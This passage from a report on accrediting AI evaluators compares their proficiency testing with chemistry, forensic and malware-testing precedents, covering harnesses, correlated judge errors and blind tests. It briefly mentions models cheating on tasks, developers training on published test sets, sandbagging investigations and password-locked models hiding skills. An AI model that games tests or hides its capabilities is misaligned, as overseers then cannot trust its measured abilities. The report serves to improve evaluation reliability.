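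The same experts would have given a poor assigned value for the SQuAD2.0 reading test. Their scores came from quite different prompts, and the average of 77.8, with a standard uncertainty of 2.7 points, doesn't describe any particular way of running the test. When a result depends on the method, chemists tell participants in advance which method defines the assigned value. The organiser of an AI test could likewise define it as the average score from one exact harness, prompt and budget, and measure that average as precisely as its resources allowed.

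That definition suits the run with the specified harness. For the run with the evaluator's own harness, the assigned value should be the best genuine performance that experts have obtained, since solving a task honestly shows that the model is able to do it. Experts who used only their routine setup would be no better a reference than the participants. A participant might still beat the experts, so the organiser should check the transcripts for cheating when a z-score is +3, and raise the assigned value if the successes are genuine.

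The other solution is to use the participants' consensus as the assigned value. This costs almost nothing, and Thompson and colleagues report that in chemistry it usually comes very close to reliable reference values. But they consider it too uncertain with fewer than about 15 laboratories. They want the variance of the assigned value to be no more than a tenth of σ². That takes 10 participants if their results have a standard deviation of σ, and 15 if it is 1.2σ. Fifteen is far more than ran the same test in any of the institutes' joint exercises.

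Scoring against the consensus can also make the best evaluators fail, as in the earlier refusal example. Suppose 15 evaluators take part, 11 with simple harnesses get about 50%, and four with better harnesses get about 62%. The median is about 50%, so if σ is 4 percentage points, the four with better harnesses get a z-score of 3 and fail. Thompson and colleagues tell organisers to plot the results and look for separate groups. If other evidence shows which group is right, the organiser should use that group's value, and otherwise give no scores for the round.

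### Three precedents from computing

NIST has checked encryption software against known answers since the 1990s, in a programme it runs with the Canadian government. Its server sends inputs to the product and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Some inputs are deliberately invalid, such as a message with a forged signature, and the product must reject them. Approval applies to a particular version in a particular operating environment. All of this carries over to parsers and rule-based graders. It can't carry over fully to judges or whole evaluations, because an AI model, unlike an encryption function, doesn't have exactly one correct output for each input.

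The anti-malware industry has had a closer equivalent since 2018, a standard for testers from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Makers of antivirus products had long complained that testers used unfair methods. Under the standard, a tester publishes its plan, notifies the makers and gives them a chance to comment, and AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the rules. AI evaluators could adopt the published plan and the right to dispute a finding. But AMTSO checks only whether the procedure is fair and open. A tester could follow the rules, use an unrepresentative collection of malware and rank the products wrongly, so an AI scheme would also need cases with known answers.

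MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, includes tests for faults in the runs that produce the results. Companies run the benchmarks themselves, so they might be tempted to sacrifice accuracy for speed. One compliance test records some answers during the speed run and compares them with those from a separate accuracy run. Another repeats the same input to see whether the system becomes suspiciously fast, a sign that it has stored the answer. AI evaluators could use both ideas with little extra work. An organiser could mix a few transcripts with known scores into a real evaluation. A test for stored answers would have caught the faulty gateway in Anand's study.

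### How often to retest

Chemistry schemes normally hold between 2 and 10 rounds a year, and Thompson and colleagues see little value in testing much less often than twice a year. There is little evidence for any particular number. The only reliable study they found showed no difference in laboratories' performance between three rounds a year and six. Singapore's accreditation of AI testers lasts 12 months, which is a long time for software that can change every week. Moonshot's verifier has already had to cover several versions of Kimi K2, each with its own reference results.

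Retesting when something changes makes more sense. The evaluator can replay the stored transcripts whenever it changes its parser, judge or judge instructions, which should take hours at most. It should check the served model before every important evaluation. It could repeat the baseline run each quarter and after any major change to the harness, including a few blind items each time.

The evaluator should test itself between rounds. Chemists analyse a control sample in every batch and plot the results, and Thompson and colleagues warn against using proficiency tests as a substitute for these checks. An AI evaluator could keep one open model unchanged and run it on a fixed set of tasks alongside each new model. If the old model's score fell from 62% to 50%, the evaluator would need to look for a fault in its testing before publishing the new model's results.

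Frequent testing also produces more false warnings. A competent evaluator that just meets the required precision gets a z-score beyond 2 about once in 20 results. With five scores in each of four rounds, it has a 64% chance of at least one warning during the year, so it shouldn't lose its approval over a single warning. Two warnings in a row on the same test would happen by chance in about one in 400 pairs of results, so they should lead to an investigation.

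The organiser also has to update the baseline model. An old open model may get stuck long before a harness runs out of memory or tokens, so testing with it can't show whether the harness would hold back a stronger model. The organiser could replace the baseline every year and use both the old and new models for one round. An evaluator who does well with the old model and badly with the new one probably has an outdated harness.

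## Could a common standard make evaluations worse?

In a baseline run, every evaluator tests the same open model with the same harness, tasks and budget. Critics worry that similar rules in real evaluations could hide a model's skill or spread one team's mistake to every other team.

### Shared or tailored harnesses

If a standard prescribed one harness for all tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that needed a feature the harness lacked would look safer than it is, and every accredited evaluator would publish the same wrong answer. OpenAI considers avoidable under-elicitation a failure of measurement, because the score doesn't measure the capability it is reported to measure.

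A fixed setup makes sense for comparing models, because if one model gets a better harness than another, nobody can tell whether the model or the harness produced the lead. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method for every model in a batch of estimates, with a small set of harnesses. When it enlarged the task set and moved to new software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup.

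METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some evidence of the downside of a fixed setup. METR mostly uses two harnesses, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so a standard that allowed only one of them would have favoured one developer's model. Neither model did significantly better in its developer's own coding product, and earlier checks on three other models found no major improvement either.

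That result may not hold for other tasks. OpenAI points to CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, where switching to Claude Code changed both measured performance and cost. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a general harness is good enough, so it has to try a tailored one too.

A fixed set of tasks also goes out of date. In a reply to critics under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher agreed that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for METR to measure accurately.

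A standard could set rules for grading and reporting but leave elicitation to each evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests something similar. It says evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders to score outputs they compare, while the right prompts and settings depend on the goal. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists tailoring the setup to the purpose as a point on which the Network's members already agree.

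This division works best if evaluators report two scores, one from a shared harness and one from a harness tailored to the model. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that can solve 50% of a set of tasks. With the shared harness, model A solves 44% and model B solves 48%. With tailored harnesses, A solves 58% and B solves 51%. Both models need safeguards, but an evaluator using only the shared harness would have concluded that neither did. The tailored scores can't show that A is the stronger model, though, because a better engineer may have built A's harness.

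Letting evaluators choose their own elicitation methods also lets them stop early and present a mediocre harness as their best effort. Since a standard can't prescribe the best setup for a model that doesn't exist yet, it can instead require evaluators to show that they are good at finding one, for instance by recovering the hidden skill of a password-locked model.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

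If all evaluators use the same judge, they will agree even when the judge is wrong. Choosing a judge from another company only partly helps, because models from different companies tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI decide which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

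Suppose two evaluators each use a judge that gets 8% of its yes-or-no marks wrong. If p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same answer is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Second evaluator's judge | Correlation of errors | Both judges wrong | First judge's errors that a comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.6% | 92% |
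| Another company's leading model | 0.56 | 4.8% | 40% |
| The same judge | 1 | 8% | 0% |

For a panel of n judges, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together were equivalent to only 1.4.

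Leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models had with each other (0.40). But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, so the evidence conflicts on how much it helps to use models from different companies. It also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that judges could share more of their errors as they improve.

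Even a different kind of tool may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with commercial scoring models. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, possibly because the human raters disagreed on some items.

Faulty human labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because two judges who are both correct will both appear wrong when the label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong, and each judge made independent mistakes on 5% of answers, the measured correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect. But they tested the small models, which were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter less than for the leading models.

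Shared tools still prevent many errors, which is a strong argument for using them. The Network recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the company behind Kimi) partly because evaluators who write all their own code make more mistakes. In an invented example, evaluators with their own tools make independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. Evaluators with a shared tool have a common error with a standard deviation of 2 points, plus individual errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in each group's average score.

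| Evaluators | Separate tools | Shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

The shared tool gives a more accurate average when only two or three evaluators run a test, and no more than three ran the same test in any of the institutes' joint exercises. But the evaluators' agreement can make the result look more accurate than it is. Two evaluators using the shared tool would usually score within 3 points of each other, even if their common error had put both of them 4 points off.

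A sensible compromise is for most evaluators to use common tools and at least one to use a different method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes between rerunning a developer's test and applying a new method. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that confidence grows when independent teams reach similar conclusions by different methods.

A varied panel can still be less accurate than a few of its best members. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but the three best models alone had reached 93.3%. Items with known answers are a better safeguard, since they reveal an error even if every evaluator makes it.

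### Preparing for the test

An evaluator that knows about a proficiency test can assign its best staff, repeat every run and have people check every mark, then go back to its usual habits after passing. Laboratories do this too. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they analyse customers' samples only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories that stop other work to concentrate on the test.

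Several studies have compared declared tests like these with blind ones, which the organiser disguises as ordinary work.

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared how up to 42 certified clinical laboratories did on declared test samples of blood and on blind ones disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the blind ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but would have failed the blind one. Still, the researchers judged most of the differences too small to matter clinically.

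The US Environmental Protection Agency ran a similar study on lead in dust and paint. The laboratories' customers slipped test samples into their next ordinary shipments. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) reports that all the laboratories had just passed a declared round with samples from the same batches, yet about 11% of their blind results were outside that round's limits. For each material, the bad results came from only three or four of the ten laboratories. The comparison is a little unfair because each laboratory had analysed only one sample of each type in the declared round, so it had fewer chances to fail there.

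*Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) describes two studies of drug-testing laboratories from the 1970s. In both, the laboratories missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested. False positives rose in one study and fell in the other. Declared tests therefore seem to make laboratories look better than they are, by an amount that varies. The effect could well be larger for AI evaluators, because elicitation depends so much on effort.

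Blind testing is rare even where it has obvious advantages. Only 10% of American forensic laboratories did it in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002. The Houston Forensic Science Center is one exception. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it introduced blind tests in six sections, alongside the declared tests that its accreditation requires. According to Mejia and colleagues, the laboratory aims for blind tests equal to 5% of its casework and spends as much on them as on declared tests. Its examiners recognised some early fakes, one because the handwriting on the form was too neat and another because the prints on a crowbar didn't match the way anyone would hold it.

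An AI evaluator would be harder to test blind than a forensic laboratory. In Houston, case managers act as intermediaries between the police and the analysts, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes such a system as necessary for blind testing. An AI evaluator usually negotiates with the developer about access, confidentiality and dates before it sees the model, and its staff often know which release is coming. If the organiser sent a modified version of a small open model instead, the staff might recognise it from its style or weak performance.

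Someone might also tell evaluators about the test. Mejia and colleagues warn that friendships between laboratory staff and police can lead to tip-offs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials told Axios their research community is small and close-knit.

At Houston's target of 5%, an evaluator with 20 assessments a year would get only one blind test, which would take as much work as a real assessment. A large evaluator could copy the case managers by having one group arrange access and pass the model to the analysts under a code name. Grading is much easier to test blind because a few extra transcripts won't stand out among thousands.

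If every evaluator used the same tasks, a developer could also train its model for just that set. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming, and proposes withholding a large part of each test set. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. If it solves 80% of the published tasks but only 60% of equally hard withheld ones, it has probably seen the published ones. A standard could therefore specify how to write and validate tasks but require new ones for each round.

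### Tests that are too dangerous to send

An organiser can't safely send every evaluator questions and answers about making a biological weapon, because each copy adds to the risk of a leak. ISED would share such datasets only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for them. Everyone else would get a description of how the dataset was created and validated, some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. This can help readers interpret a result, but the organiser can't use it to test an evaluator who lacks clearance.

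Alternatively, an evaluator could show that it can elicit and grade a long chemical procedure by testing models on a harmless proxy, such as making a dye rather than a nerve agent. But a model has no reason to refuse to explain how to make a dye, so the proxy can't show whether the evaluator handles refusals properly. A judge that notices a missing step in the dye recipe might still overlook the step that matters most in making a weapon.

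Even real test items may not measure the intended capability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers check whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to create a bioweapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Success with a harmless proxy is even weaker evidence that an evaluator can measure the dangerous capability.

The other option is a secure site, where vetted evaluators work with the dangerous items on the organiser's computers. This solves the problem of realism, but an evaluator may have to work without its usual harness and host, so the test could miss faults in them. Site rules may also prevent it from sending answers to a judge that runs on a company's servers. Small firms and foreign teams might be unable to get clearance, which would leave the organiser with too few participants for a reliable consensus value.

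The organiser could check the proxy by giving both tests to five vetted evaluators and seeing whether it ranked them in the same order as the real items. Even five evaluators could provide useful evidence, because the rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times. The Forum says the field still needs to develop secure testing environments, and the Network's members have not agreed on what evaluators should share.

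### Is it too early for a certificate?

The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a young field with evolving methods and few organisations able to do the work. It acknowledges that results are hard to compare without technical standards, but presents standards as a longer-term project that should develop alongside the science. The Forum's members have an interest in delay, since their own models would be tested. But fathomai, which wants accreditation, also calls the science young and concedes that for many questions nobody yet knows how to measure the answer.

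If accreditation came before reliable methods, buyers might trust results they shouldn't. Even in mature fields, accreditation doesn't guarantee better measurements. In a comparison that the International Atomic Energy Agency helped organise, laboratories measured two naturally radioactive materials. *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise* reports that accredited and unaccredited laboratories were about equally accurate, but that accredited laboratories were less often acceptably precise. For one material, 54% of their results were acceptably precise, compared with 71% from unaccredited laboratories. For the other, the figures were 55% and 64%. This was a single exercise, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

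*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to checking the calibration of an instrument. An instrument that passes may still give wrong readings in the field, though failing would rule out any claim that it is accurate. A certificate limited to one kind of work, such as grading jailbreak transcripts, would be less misleading than a general one, especially if it gave the firm's error rates in the test.

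A conformance test could drive out small evaluators because of the staff time it would take. At the pace of the UK team's sandbagging investigation, a 34-model test would take about 1,600 person-hours, which is roughly 8% of a ten-person team's working year but 40% of a two-person team's. Certificates for single kinds of work would take less time. But the lack of accreditation also hurts small firms because, according to fathomai, a large company that needs an evaluation now tends to call one of a few well-known evaluators.

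Shea Brown of BABL AI told the newsletter that accreditation is the first infrastructure he would build. He also wants shared benchmarks or tightly defined tests, because results are hard to compare when each firm invents its own methods. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that evaluators paid by the companies they assess will always look partial, so accreditors need to supervise them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site, describes an emerging consensus among leading experts that the shortcomings of current evaluations need prompt attention.

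Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, doesn't want to wait for a standard either, but she would prescribe less detail than Brown. She would specify the goals that an evaluation must achieve rather than the exact test. Her clients' products include an AI assistant for drivers, and no existing benchmark measures whether it distracts them. She says she has to help every client define what good performance means, which is hard to do at scale without clear standards.

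The White House favours leaving more to the companies. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should reach a consensus on what they want. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety group SaferAI, welcomed the companies' recent steps towards transparency but said those steps depend on goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

Developers' incentives are part of the argument for taking measurement out of their hands. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, and can change them before the next release. It has a commercial reason to make the model look skilled in its advertising and harmless in its safety report. Curi also reports that some current evaluation practices grew out of marketing. An outside evaluator could give every company the same test, which would make comparisons fairer even if the test were imperfect.

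Outside evaluators face doubts about their independence. Critics have pointed to personal and professional ties between METR and the companies it examines. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. A proficiency test could show whether METR's results are accurate, but not whether METR would publish an unwelcome result about a company where its staff have friends. Conflict-of-interest rules would have to address that risk, and a standards body could write them now because they don't depend on progress in measuring AI.
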